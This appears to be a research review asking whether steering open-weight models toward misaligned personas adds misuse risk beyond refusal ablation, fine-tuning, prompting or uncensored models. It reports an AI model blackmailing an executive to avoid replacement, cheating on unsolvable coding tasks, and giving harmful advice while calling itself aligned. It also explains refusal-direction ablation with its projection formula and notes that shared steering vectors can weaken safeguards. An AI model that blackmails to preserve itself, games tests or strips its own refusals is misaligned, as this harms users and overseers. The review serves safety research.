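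All of these tests consist of harmful requests, so they measure compliance. A model with no ill will that did whatever its user asked would score very badly on them. The tests also differ in what counts as harmful. HEx-PHI requires the highest score on a five-point scale, while StrongREJECT counts any answer that isn't a refusal and is at least slightly specific or convincing. Cao and colleagues call the result emergent misalignment, but they note in their review of earlier work that emergently misaligned models can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers in open-ended conversation. Compliance and ill will can therefore occur separately, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

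Wang et al. and Vetter et al. asked steered models open-ended questions, and some of the models volunteered harm, giving malicious answers to people who had not asked for anything harmful. However, the misalignment rate counts threats and boasts together with bad advice, so it doesn't distinguish a model that would hurt a trusting user from one that only sounds as if it would.

Compliance is enough to make the induced character harmful, because a model that writes working malware on request is dangerous whatever its personality. If compliance is the main danger, the villainous character may be incidental, and someone misusing the model would have no particular reason to want one.

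### When self-description and conduct disagree

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether a misaligned model describes itself as misaligned, in which case a few questions about its character would show what it was likely to do. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, asked each resulting model 350 questions ten times each, and counted how often the worst of the ten answers was clearly harmful. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

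The models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description of themselves 96% to 100% of the time. This matched their conduct, since their worst answers were harmful for 87% to 93% of the questions. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time, even though their worst answers were harmful for 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

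The same split appeared when Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its harmless ones 97% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues call the first type of model coherent-persona and the second inverted-persona. A smaller set of tests on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

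In a preliminary look at the activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model, which suggests how one could change without the other. The agreement between behaviour and self-assessment in the coherent-persona models doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model playing a malicious assistant would call itself malicious to stay in character.

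These models were fine-tuned, not steered. If the same separation holds under steering, one added direction could make a model say it is evil but still give sound advice, while another could make it give dangerous advice and still call itself a helpful assistant. The model that says it is evil would then be easier to detect and less harmful. Someone checking a steered model would learn more from its answers to ordinary questions than from asking it to describe itself.

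### Steered models that can act

A character that pursues harm matters most when the model can send emails, run code or delete files. Few published experiments steer such a model, and the ones described here used directions for emotions, working habits and awareness of being tested, not for misaligned characters.

Steering can change actions as well as words. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), an unsteered model made 67 tool calls, of which 78% were questions to the user and none ran code. With a direction for autonomy added, it made 111 calls, of which 5% were questions and 48% ran code. A direction meant to make the model defer to its user also reduced the questions, to 16%. All five directions tested mainly made the model more autonomous, so a direction's name was a poor guide to its effect.

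The closest result to a steered model pursuing harm comes from research on emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then computed a direction for each emotion from a difference of average activations. One of their tests puts the model in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail 22% of the time without steering. Adding the desperation direction raised that rate, and adding the calm direction lowered it.

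The model pursued blackmail without being asked to. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. An induced character can therefore do damage that doesn't serve the person who induced it.

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. Adding the desperation direction made it cheat more often, and in some cases its written reasoning remained composed and methodical. Subtracting the calm direction also increased cheating, but filled the text with capital letters and outbursts. The tone of the text predicted the model's conduct no better than the fine-tuned models' descriptions of themselves predicted theirs.

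Persona vectors appear in Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) reports that steering towards positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while steering towards negative emotions or personas associated with rigour, such as a perfectionist, made it take fewer. Peiris doubts that these directions represent feelings or characters. Paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a trait, both reduced destructive actions, perhaps because both place the model in a situation that calls for care. If so, a direction labelled "evil" might also represent a kind of situation, and its effect on a model with tools would be hard to predict from the villainous prose it produces.

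Anthropic's system card for the same model, a report on its safety tests, covers compliance separately from other kinds of misconduct. The company took an early version of the model and subtracted directions linked to awareness of being tested. The largest effect was that the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception increased only slightly, with no conversation scoring above 4 out of 10, and there was little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. In this case at least, steering increased the model's willingness to help with harm much more than its tendency to pursue harm itself. The subtracted directions had nothing to do with malicious characters, though, and adding a direction for such a character could produce a different balance. To find out, someone would have to steer an open-weight model that can use tools towards a misaligned character, give it both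 harmless and harmful tasks, and count the damage it did unasked separately from the damage it did on request.

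## How adding a misaligned character differs from removing refusal

Someone with white-box access to a model can remove its refusals without changing the rest of its behaviour, a technique called refusal ablation. If the main danger of an added character is that the model starts carrying out harmful requests, refusal ablation produces that result more directly, and persona directions might only be a roundabout way of doing what people can already do to open-weight models. Persona directions would deserve separate attention if the induced character also did harm that nobody had asked for, or if it weakened refusals through a different mechanism.

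### Removing the refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They used a difference of averages, but contrasted requests instead of answers. They gave each model a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded its activations just before it would begin to answer, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average. This produced many candidate directions per model. They kept the one that best ended refusals when removed and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model as little as possible.

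To remove the direction, they projected it out of the activations:

h' = h − (h · r)r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose the activation h has h · r = 3 for a harmful request and 0.1 for a harmless one. Projection subtracts 3r for the harmful request and only 0.1r for the harmless one, so it barely changes the activation for the harmless one. Steering with a persona direction v adds the same αv to every activation, whatever the user has asked.

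Removing the direction ended most refusals of harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe rose from 3% to 85%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues selected each direction for working both ways, which partly explains the symmetry. But selection could not guarantee that such a direction existed, and they found one in all 13 models.

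Subtracting a fixed amount of the refusal direction, as in ordinary steering, ended refusals in Llama 3 8B just as well as projection did, but it interfered more with the model's other behavior. One measure of this is the model's loss when predicting text it would normally have written, which was 0.20 with no intervention, 0.21 with projection and 0.44 with subtraction.

Most of the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed after projection. But the largest model in each family lost between 1 and 3.5 percentage points on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The test's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse.

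Removing the refusal direction made some models more compliant than others. Three Qwen models then complied with 78% to 84% of another set of harmful requests. Three Llama 2 models, also with the direction removed, complied with 61% to 80% without their developer's default instructions, but only 4% to 23% with them. Something besides the refusal direction was evidently still causing the Llama models to refuse.

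### The two interventions compared

| | Refusal ablation | Adding a misaligned character |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the activation | Removes whatever it contains of r | Adds a fixed amount of v |
| Is the direction necessary for the behaviour? | Largely, since most refusals end without it | No, since other features can also produce misalignment |
| Is it sufficient? | Yes, since adding r causes refusals | Sometimes, depending on the direction and the model |
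| Effect on harmless requests | Almost none | Some answers become malicious |
| Effect on harmful requests | The model carries out most of them | Varies, and few studies test it |
| What the user gets | Obedience | Ill will, obedience or both |

A misuser can remove refusals by ablating the refusal direction only if that direction is necessary for refusing. Otherwise, the model would still refuse. To add a misaligned character, the misuser only needs a persona direction that is sufficient to bring it out, even if the model could also produce that character in other ways.

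The experiments by Vetter and colleagues and the BLOCK-EM results suggested that misalignment can arise through several features. Anyone trying to make a model safe therefore can't rely on removing one direction to disable a misaligned character, even though this works well for disabling refusals.

Refusal ablation does roughly the same thing to each request, turning a refusal into an answer, while adding a persona direction produces a mixture of bad behaviours that depends on the direction. Wang and colleagues tested their ten features on a wider range of questions and found that adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it get more facts wrong. Adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

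The simplest way to tell the two kinds of model apart is to ask for something harmless. Arditi and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B after removing its refusal direction. Its answers about small businesses, Mexican foods and types of software were nearly indistinguishable from the original model's, and often identical. The model could also write out a standard refusal when a user asked for one, so the intervention had not just blocked certain phrases. When the researchers asked which of five requests it would accept, it still answered that it would reject the harmful ones, but with incoherent reasons.

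In these preliminary observations of a single model, the model stopped declining requests but otherwise behaved and described itself as it had before. By contrast, Vetter and colleagues' steered models gave malicious answers to open-ended questions that contained no harmful request.

### A model trained to answer everything

OpenAI has a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. Its developers filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of its training examples, then rewarded it for answering whatever it was asked. If refusal training were all that suppressed a misaligned character in a chat model, this version should behave like that character.

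Wang and colleagues asked this model their 44 questions, which include requests for health advice, prompts asking what it would do as ruler of the world, and messages from people in distress. Hardly any call for a refusal, so a model that never refused anything could still score 0%, the same score as the ordinary GPT-4o. The helpful-only model scored 7%.

The misaligned answers fell into a few narrow categories. In about half, the model recommended suicide to someone with an everyday problem. Most of the others were lists of insults that nobody had asked for or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The answers showed no sign of the general malice that appears after training on insecure code or bad advice.

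Even 7% may overstate the effect of lacking refusals alone. The model's developers had left out refusal training, but they had also trained it to produce cruel insults and instructions for self-harm on request, and it seems to have begun producing such material in answer to questions that did not call for it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the misbehaviour came from this helpful-only training. A cleaner test would remove the refusal direction from an ordinary chat model and ask it the same 44 questions. The near-identical answers from Llama 3 8B suggest that such a model would score below 7%, though that comparison involved a different model and only a few questions.

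When the researchers fine-tuned the helpful-only model on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training. A model can therefore lack refusals without being malicious, and it can become malicious whether or not it learned to refuse. This is strong evidence that lacking refusals and being malicious are separate, at least in GPT-4o.

Adding a misaligned character and removing refusal may not be completely independent. Wang and colleagues rewarded two versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad answers. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the version with safety training. They suggest that the starting model matters more in this kind of training because the model learns from its own answers instead of copying someone else's. If so, safety training offers some protection by making bad answers rarer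 at the start.

The helpful-only GPT-4o also shows why a misalignment rate needs to come with a description of the misaligned answers. Fine-tuning this model on harmless answers written by people raised its rate to as much as three times the original. But the misaligned answers were still mostly of the same few kinds, so the training had made a narrow fault more frequent without making the model broadly misaligned. A researcher who looked only at the rate could easily have mistaken this for emergent misalignment.

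### Several kinds of refusal

A chat model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because it is incomplete, or because it asks for something the model cannot do, such as describe its childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the Gemma model, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost unrelated. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

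Adding the different directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues chose 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless, so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each kind. Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly all the requests, including the harmless ones. An exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left the Qwen model's refusal rate about the same. The directions differed in how they made the models refuse. One made them point out that they were not human, another made them briefly express confusion, and others made them give moral judgements or professional disclaimers.

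SAE features offer an explanation. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features active in all kinds of refusal, and a longer list specific to one or a few kinds. Each direction includes the shared core, so adding any of them causes refusals. The specific features affect how the refusals are worded.

It is less clear how broadly removing one direction affects refusals. The researchers report that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals fall sharply, while the models still declined about 30% to 50% of incomplete, impossible and similar requests. But on a pool of harmful requests that the models normally refused, removing the same direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, compared with 70% to 87% for a direction averaged over all 11 kinds. These results are hard to reconcile, since the first suggests that removing the safety direction should have had a large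 effect on that pool too.

Both results imply that the original account was too simple, because one direction derived from dangerous requests does not control every refusal. But they offer little reassurance about misuse, because someone misusing a model has no interest in making it answer incomplete questions, and the averaged direction, which captures the part the directions share, removed most refusals in all three models. Joad and colleagues note that people already use refusal ablation to make uncensored models.

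### Recognising harm without refusing it

Arditi and colleagues named their refusal direction for its effect on the model's behavior, but acknowledged that it might represent something like harm or danger. If it does, removing it would make the model treat a request for malware as an ordinary programming task. If it represents only the decision to decline, the model would still represent the request as harmful but would carry it out.

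Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They looked at activations at the end of the user's request and just before the model's answer. The most informative cases were mistakes, in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations just before the answer resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. The activations therefore seem to represent harm first and the decision to refuse slightly later.

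The researchers computed a separate direction at each of the two places, then designed a test in which the directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and it normally answered no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction usually left it as no. When the request was harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the model call it harmless, but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

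The harmfulness and refusal directions are still connected. In Llama 3 8B, adding the harmfulness direction to ordinary harmless requests caused refusals up to 94% of the time, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. The effect was much weaker in the other two models. Perhaps recognising harm helps lead a model to refuse, more strongly in some models than in others.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then accepted harmful requests they had not seen before, but their activations at the end of those requests still marked them as harmful about as strongly as before fine-tuning. A developer could use this signal to detect misuse on its own servers, but someone running a downloaded copy would have no reason to run the detector.

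These findings suggest that a model without refusals still represents harm but stops acting on that representation, so it can presumably still avoid doing harm when its user wants something harmless. A malicious character would instead use the representation to cause harm, since a model can't deliberately hurt someone without representing what would hurt them. None of these studies measured the harmfulness direction while adding a misaligned persona, so this claim about malicious characters is an inference.

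### Whether a persona direction controls refusal

The evidence so far treats character and refusal as separate mechanisms, but Zhong and Li (2026) argue in a workshop paper, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, that a model's persona determines whether it expresses a refusal it has already computed. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they found a direction for a "compliant" persona by contrasting instructions to be compliant with instructions to be the opposite. They then added the direction and gave each model the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

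In Llama, refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but 56% of the answers were degenerate, meaning incoherent or otherwise broken, so the effect is less like refusal ablation than it looks. The remaining 42% counted as getting past the refusal. Estimates of the harm also depended on the grader. One safety classifier judged 42% of the answers unsafe, while StrongREJECT's own grader gave a figure of 7%. In Qwen, refusals fell from 69% to 32%, and degenerate answers rose from 26% to 38%. By comparison, refusal ablation in the earlier Llama 3 8B produced unsafe answers 85% of the time with almost no loss of fluency.

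Zhong and Li base their claim mainly on a test in which they added the persona direction and then projected it out again. In Llama this restored refusals to 96.8%, while projecting out a random direction left them at 1.6%. But the 96.8% came from adding and removing the direction at the same layer. The projection undid the addition before any later layer could respond to it, so refusals would have returned to normal whatever the direction represented. Projecting the direction out at later layers is a more informative test, because by then it has influenced part of the computation. Refusals in Llama then recovered to 86% at one layer and 50% at another, which suggests that the direction acts late in the computation.

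The same-layer test removes all of the compliant direction from the activation at that layer, including the amount the model normally has. If that normal amount were holding refusals back, removing it should have made the models refuse more often. Llama already refused almost every time, so its rate could barely rise, but Qwen's refusal rate went from 69% to 67%. Projecting the direction out at a later layer gave 76%. A strong push along the compliant direction can clearly override refusal, but there is much less evidence that this persona controls refusal in an unsteered model.

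Another experiment tested whether adding the refusal direction would cancel the effect of the compliant persona. Adding it early in the computation did not restore refusals in either model. Adding it late raised Llama's refusal rate to between 43% and 66% and returned Qwen's to normal. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal and that the persona prevents it from affecting the answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. However, the persona direction also produced many broken answers, which would hide a refusal too.

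The result also provides little evidence about misaligned characters. A persona defined by compliance is close to the absence of refusal, so it is not very surprising that adding it reduces refusals. Zhong and Li also extracted directions for evil, callous, hostile and arrogant personas and confirmed that adding them made the models' answers more hostile, but they did not test how these directions affected refusals.

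The closest evidence comes from the direction that Cao and colleagues derived from insecure code. It raised harmful compliance, but it may reduce refusals as well as change the model's character. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis found that steering a model away from its assistant character increased harmful answers only slightly. Zhong and Li's measurements are consistent with that finding. In both of their models, the refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis (cosine similarities of −0.12 and −0.06), so a model can probably move far from its usual character without losing much of its tendency to refuse.

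### Weaker refusals from harmless steering

If persona directions weaken refusal, the persona's misalignment may not be the cause. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests. The vectors changed this rate in every model, usually by less than 15 percentage points. Combining steering with simple jailbreak prompts produced much larger changes, ranging from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase.

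A trait's name did not always predict how its vector would affect safety. Sycophancy and openness generally made the models less safe, as might be expected, but a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made them refuse more, even when a request was harmless. A hostile attitude can therefore come with less obedience. Chat models learn to decline to write text that expresses such an attitude, which might explain why the vector overlaps with refusal. An "evil" direction could conceivably have the same side effect, in which case someone who added it to make a model comply with harmful requests would get a hostile model that still refused.

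Li and colleagues found that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect well. Vectors pointing partly against the refusal direction led to more unsafe answers, and those pointing partly along it led to fewer. Under one of the jailbreak prompts, this overlap accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but it predicted nothing in the smallest. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a change of only 0.1 in cosine similarity with the refusal direction was associated with a difference of about 18 percentage points in unsafe answers for each unit of steering strength.

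Zhong and Li argue that their compliant persona does not work by cancelling the refusal direction, because its cosine similarity with that direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, when exact opposites would score −1. But in Li and colleagues' larger models, overlaps of that size would be associated with substantial effects, so partial cancellation could explain some of what Zhong and Li attribute to persona.

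Cancellation probably doesn't explain the whole effect, however. Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction and repeated their tests. The effect should have disappeared if the overlap were its only cause, but it shrank by only about 15% to 25% on average in the five larger models. They suggest that either refusal involves more than one dimension, which agrees with Joad and colleagues' results, or later layers recreate the removed part.

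Even a vector for formatting can make a model less safe. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that a developer might use to make a model more useful. One was meant to stop the model refusing harmless requests, and another to make it answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1% in one of the three models tested, and correctly formatted answers became more common in all three. But both vectors also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially when an automated program kept rewording the requests to get past the models' defences.

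The JSON result is more informative than the compliance result because JSON has nothing to do with safety, whereas Xiong and colleagues made the compliance vector by finding a direction for refusal and reversing its sign. Their explanation is that a model commits to refusing in its first few words, so anything that makes it begin differently, such as with the opening bracket of a JSON file, makes a refusal less likely. They also cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which steering with random directions sometimes broke a model's safety training.

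An increase in harmful compliance after adding a misaligned persona is therefore weak evidence about the persona unless the researchers also test a harmless vector of the same strength. Cao and colleagues came close to this with their direction from secure code. A better experiment would match the vectors' lengths and remove the persona direction's overlap with refusal, preferably with all the kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues identified. Any remaining harmful compliance could come from the character itself, and malicious answers to harmless questions would show that the character was also hostile to users.

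## What a misuser gains beyond prompts, fine-tuning and uncensored models

Anyone who can steer an open-weight model can also prompt it to play a villain, fine-tune it, or replace it with a copy whose refusals someone else has already removed. The third premise of the worry holds only if persona steering gives a misuser something these alternatives do not, or achieves the same result with much less effort.

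### Marginal risk and its baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open-weight models as the amount by which they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. The same subtraction works for a technique:

marginal risk of steering = risk when misusers can steer − risk when they cannot

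The result depends on the baseline, the world that the second term describes. If the developer never released the weights in that world, the difference includes nearly everything people do with open weights, such as refusal ablation. If the weights are public and misusers have every method except steering, the difference comes from steering alone. The third premise is only about steering, so it requires the baseline with public weights.

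Kapoor and colleagues recommend that researchers analyse a kind of misuse in six steps: say who would carry it out and how, describe the risk that exists anyway, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged the analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies, each of which covered a different kind of misuse.

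They also worked through two examples of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers have long had automated tools and defenders can use open models too. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it considerable. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but fine-tuned open models let non-experts do it easily and target a particular person. Persona steering could likewise add risk just by making an existing harm easier to cause.

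This method covers only kinds of misuse somebody has thought of. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made at a model's release does not establish how much harm people could do with it later.

### What each method requires

How easy a method is depends on who uses it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang designed the taxonomy for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its levels of technical skill are useful here too. Basic attackers write prompts in an existing interface, intermediate ones run a model independently, advanced ones build software around it, and experts change its weights, for instance by fine-tuning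 or refusal ablation. Pioneers, the highest level, do things the field had not thought possible.

Zhang warns that evaluations that assume different attackers can seem to measure the same marginal risk even though they start from different baselines. The taxonomy has no separate category for persona steering. To use it, an attacker must run the model themselves with software that overwrites its activations, which suggests at least an advanced attacker.

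| Method | Access needed | Work for the misuser | Is the change in the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a villain in a prompt | Any chat model | Writing a description | No |
| Downloading an uncensored model | Suitable hardware | Choosing one | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a company's fine-tuning service | Collecting examples and training | Yes |
| Persona steering | White-box access | Finding and testing a direction, then running altered software | Not normally |

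The levels describe the skill needed to make a modified model. Using one takes much less skill, because an expert can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for others to run. Someone could also share a persona vector, but the recipient would still need software to apply it.

Wicaksana and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the resources needed to steer a model towards evil, sycophantic or hallucinating behaviour. They say the need for white-box access limits the risk, and that earlier work had already published the vectors. They are comparing their method with other steering methods, so it saves no resources for a misuser who would otherwise write a prompt or download an uncensored model.

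### The supply of uncensored models

An uncensored model is an open-weight model without working safeguards, usually because someone has removed its refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026 to Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models. Users had also made 8,164 compressed copies of these models that run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made about half of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models still exist elsewhere.

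Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of a model's internals. Then a developer released a tool that does it with a single command. People produced about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of people or groups making them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

These figures are approximate. 10a Labs counted repositories, and several repositories can hold the same model. A single AI classifier sorted 17,727 candidates, and nobody compared its decisions with human judgements. 10a Labs also searched only for models whose makers had removed refusals, so the survey could not have found anyone steering a model towards a misaligned character.

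An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by tracing links between models and the models or data they came from. This is close to the 10a Labs total for originals and copies combined, but the match is partly a coincidence because the studies cover different periods and use different definitions. Lin and colleagues also count base models that never had safeguards, including the most downloaded model in their study, which has almost 20 million downloads.

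About three quarters of the models in the earlier study were compressed copies. Of the rest, developers made 1,620 by training or fine-tuning, 744 by merging models and 548 by refusal ablation. Persona steering is not among the methods, though a study of uploaded models would be unlikely to find it.

### Someone who wants a compliant tool

The easiest way to get a model's help with malware or fraud is to download an uncensored one. Lin and colleagues tested 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones on 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models answered without a recognisable refusal 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary ones. Two AI graders rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and their ratings averaged above 4 for the uncensored models and below 2 for the ordinary ones.

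They also compared samples of uncensored models with the original models. Fine-tuning had raised the share of requests answered from 21% to 78%, and refusal ablation from 13% to 68%. Cao and colleagues' steered models gave harmful answers to between 15% and 62% of a different set of requests. The studies used different models and graders, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they give a misuser no reason to prefer steering.

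A misuser may also need only a prompt. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared prompted personas with steered ones. They built 25 personas from five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, and included a few manipulative or narcissistic ones. They induced each persona with a short written description or by steering the model with directions for the persona's traits, then made about 380 harmful requests. The table shows the average share of answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

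| Model | Persona set by a prompt | Persona set by steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Prompting produced more unsafe answers than steering in three of the four models. The researchers used the same steering strength for every model, so someone who adjusted it for each one might get more unsafe answers. Llama's high rate under steering also depends on the strength, and it fell below the rate for prompting when the steering was much weaker.

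Even in Llama, the extra unsafe answers had little to do with villainy, since the most dangerous steered persona was highly conscientious and agreeable. When steering and prompting were matched for how strongly the persona showed in ordinary conversation, it gave unsafe answers 82% of the time when steered and 4% when prompted. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the conscientiousness direction, which points away from the refusal direction in Llama. A misuser who wanted obedience would have done better with this persona than with a malicious one, and could remove refusals directly without using a persona.

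Prompts were also more predictable than steering. A persona that was dangerous when prompted in one model tended to be dangerous in the others, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. The ranking of steered personas did not carry over between models, so a misuser would have to test them again on each new model.

People who build malicious applications seem to have settled on uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend one. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. The malware generators and hacking tools were conventional programs whose malicious behaviour came from prompts and surrounding software, without further changes to the model.

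The 25% figure needs some caution. In the study by Lin and colleagues, two specialists read the repositories by hand and, using a different definition, judged only 14 of 229 applications to be malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling. Even so, neither study suggests that builders of malicious tools lack a compliant model. A newly released model might not have an uncensored version for a while, but anyone able to steer it could probably ablate its refusals too. Steering therefore adds almost nothing for this misuser.

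### Someone who runs a hostile character for others

An operator might instead want a character that flatters, frightens or manipulates the people who talk to it. The character has to stay coherent through long conversations and serve the operator's purpose. The easiest method is probably to give an uncensored model a written description of the character.

Operators already use uncensored models to run characters, although most of these characters are not hostile. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that use uncensored models, 37 of which offered erotic role-play. Developers advertised 3,446 uncensored models for erotic role-play and 238 for hateful or insulting speech. There is clearly a market for characters that ordinary chat models refuse to play, but much less sign of demand for malicious ones.

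An operator can build a hostile character into a model by fine-tuning it, without using a persona direction. One application in the study imitates Adolf Hitler. Its developer fine-tuned a model of about 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. Lin and colleagues gave it 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred. It answered nearly all of them, and its responses averaged about 4 out of 5 for harmfulness, while two ordinary models refused more than 90% of the prompts.

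Steering might still have some advantages. Users can sometimes get a model to reveal its prompt, and the prompt's influence may fade over a long conversation, whereas a direction acts at every token. The operator could also vary the steering strength α to make the character gentler with some users and more aggressive with others. These are inferences from how steering works. Testing them properly would require running the same malicious character by prompt, by fine-tuning and by steering, and measuring the harm to users over many exchanges.

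Existing results suggest that a misuser would have trouble getting consistently evil answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested evil vectors on a base model at a strength chosen to keep its answers coherent. The average evil score started at 1.6 out of 100 and rose by only 10 to 13 points, and the effect varied widely between answers. A misuser could steer more strongly, but the answers would become somewhat less coherent.

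An "evil" direction may also produce more than one kind of evil. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the answers used to build their vectors by motive, they mostly found harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure. A manipulator could use the first kind, but open cruelty would probably drive people away.

Fine-tuning shares some of steering's advantages, since it also acts throughout a conversation and leaves no prompt to reveal. Weckauff and colleagues found that it can also produce a model that gives harmful answers but describes itself as aligned. Steering can vary the character's strength for each user, which is harder by other means, although an operator could approximate it by switching between prompts. Steering probably adds little risk here too, but the evidence is weaker than for the compliant tool because few studies measure how a hostile character affects the people who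 talk to it.

### Someone who passes off an altered model

A misuser might want people to trust a model without knowing that someone has changed it. If the misuser runs the model as an online service, renaming it can be enough to deceive them. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that hid the origin of two uncensored models by giving them new names. The users had presumably come for uncensored content, so this isn't an example of a hostile character in disguise, but it shows how little customers can find out about the model behind a service.

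A host can also write a hidden prompt, which is the easiest way to change a model's character without telling its users. Neither steering nor a hidden prompt changes the model's files, so comparing them with the official release would not reveal either one. Customers of an online service usually cannot check the files anyway.

A misuser who wants others to download the altered model needs the change to be in the weights. Fine-tuning puts it there, and a small dataset can be enough, as it was for GPT-4o. With ordinary steering, the misuser would also have to persuade recipients to run additional software. Building the change into the weights would avoid this, but the resulting model would have no obvious advantage over a fine-tuned one.

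Steering does create a new opportunity for misuse when people share vectors. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed in laboratory tests that a shared vector can have its advertised effect on harmless requests while also weakening a model's safeguards. The victim is someone who uses steering for ordinary purposes and trusts another person's vector. This risk would not exist without steering, so it counts towards steering's marginal risk. However, it comes from weakened refusals and doesn't involve a misaligned character. It also grows only as more people use vectors made by strangers.

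### Evidence of real misuse

Moskvoretskii and colleagues say they know of no publicly reported large-scale incident attributable to persona-vector steering. This does not rule out small or private misuse, which would be hard to detect. A person can steer a downloaded model at home without uploading anything, and recipients of the text could not tell that it came from a steered model.

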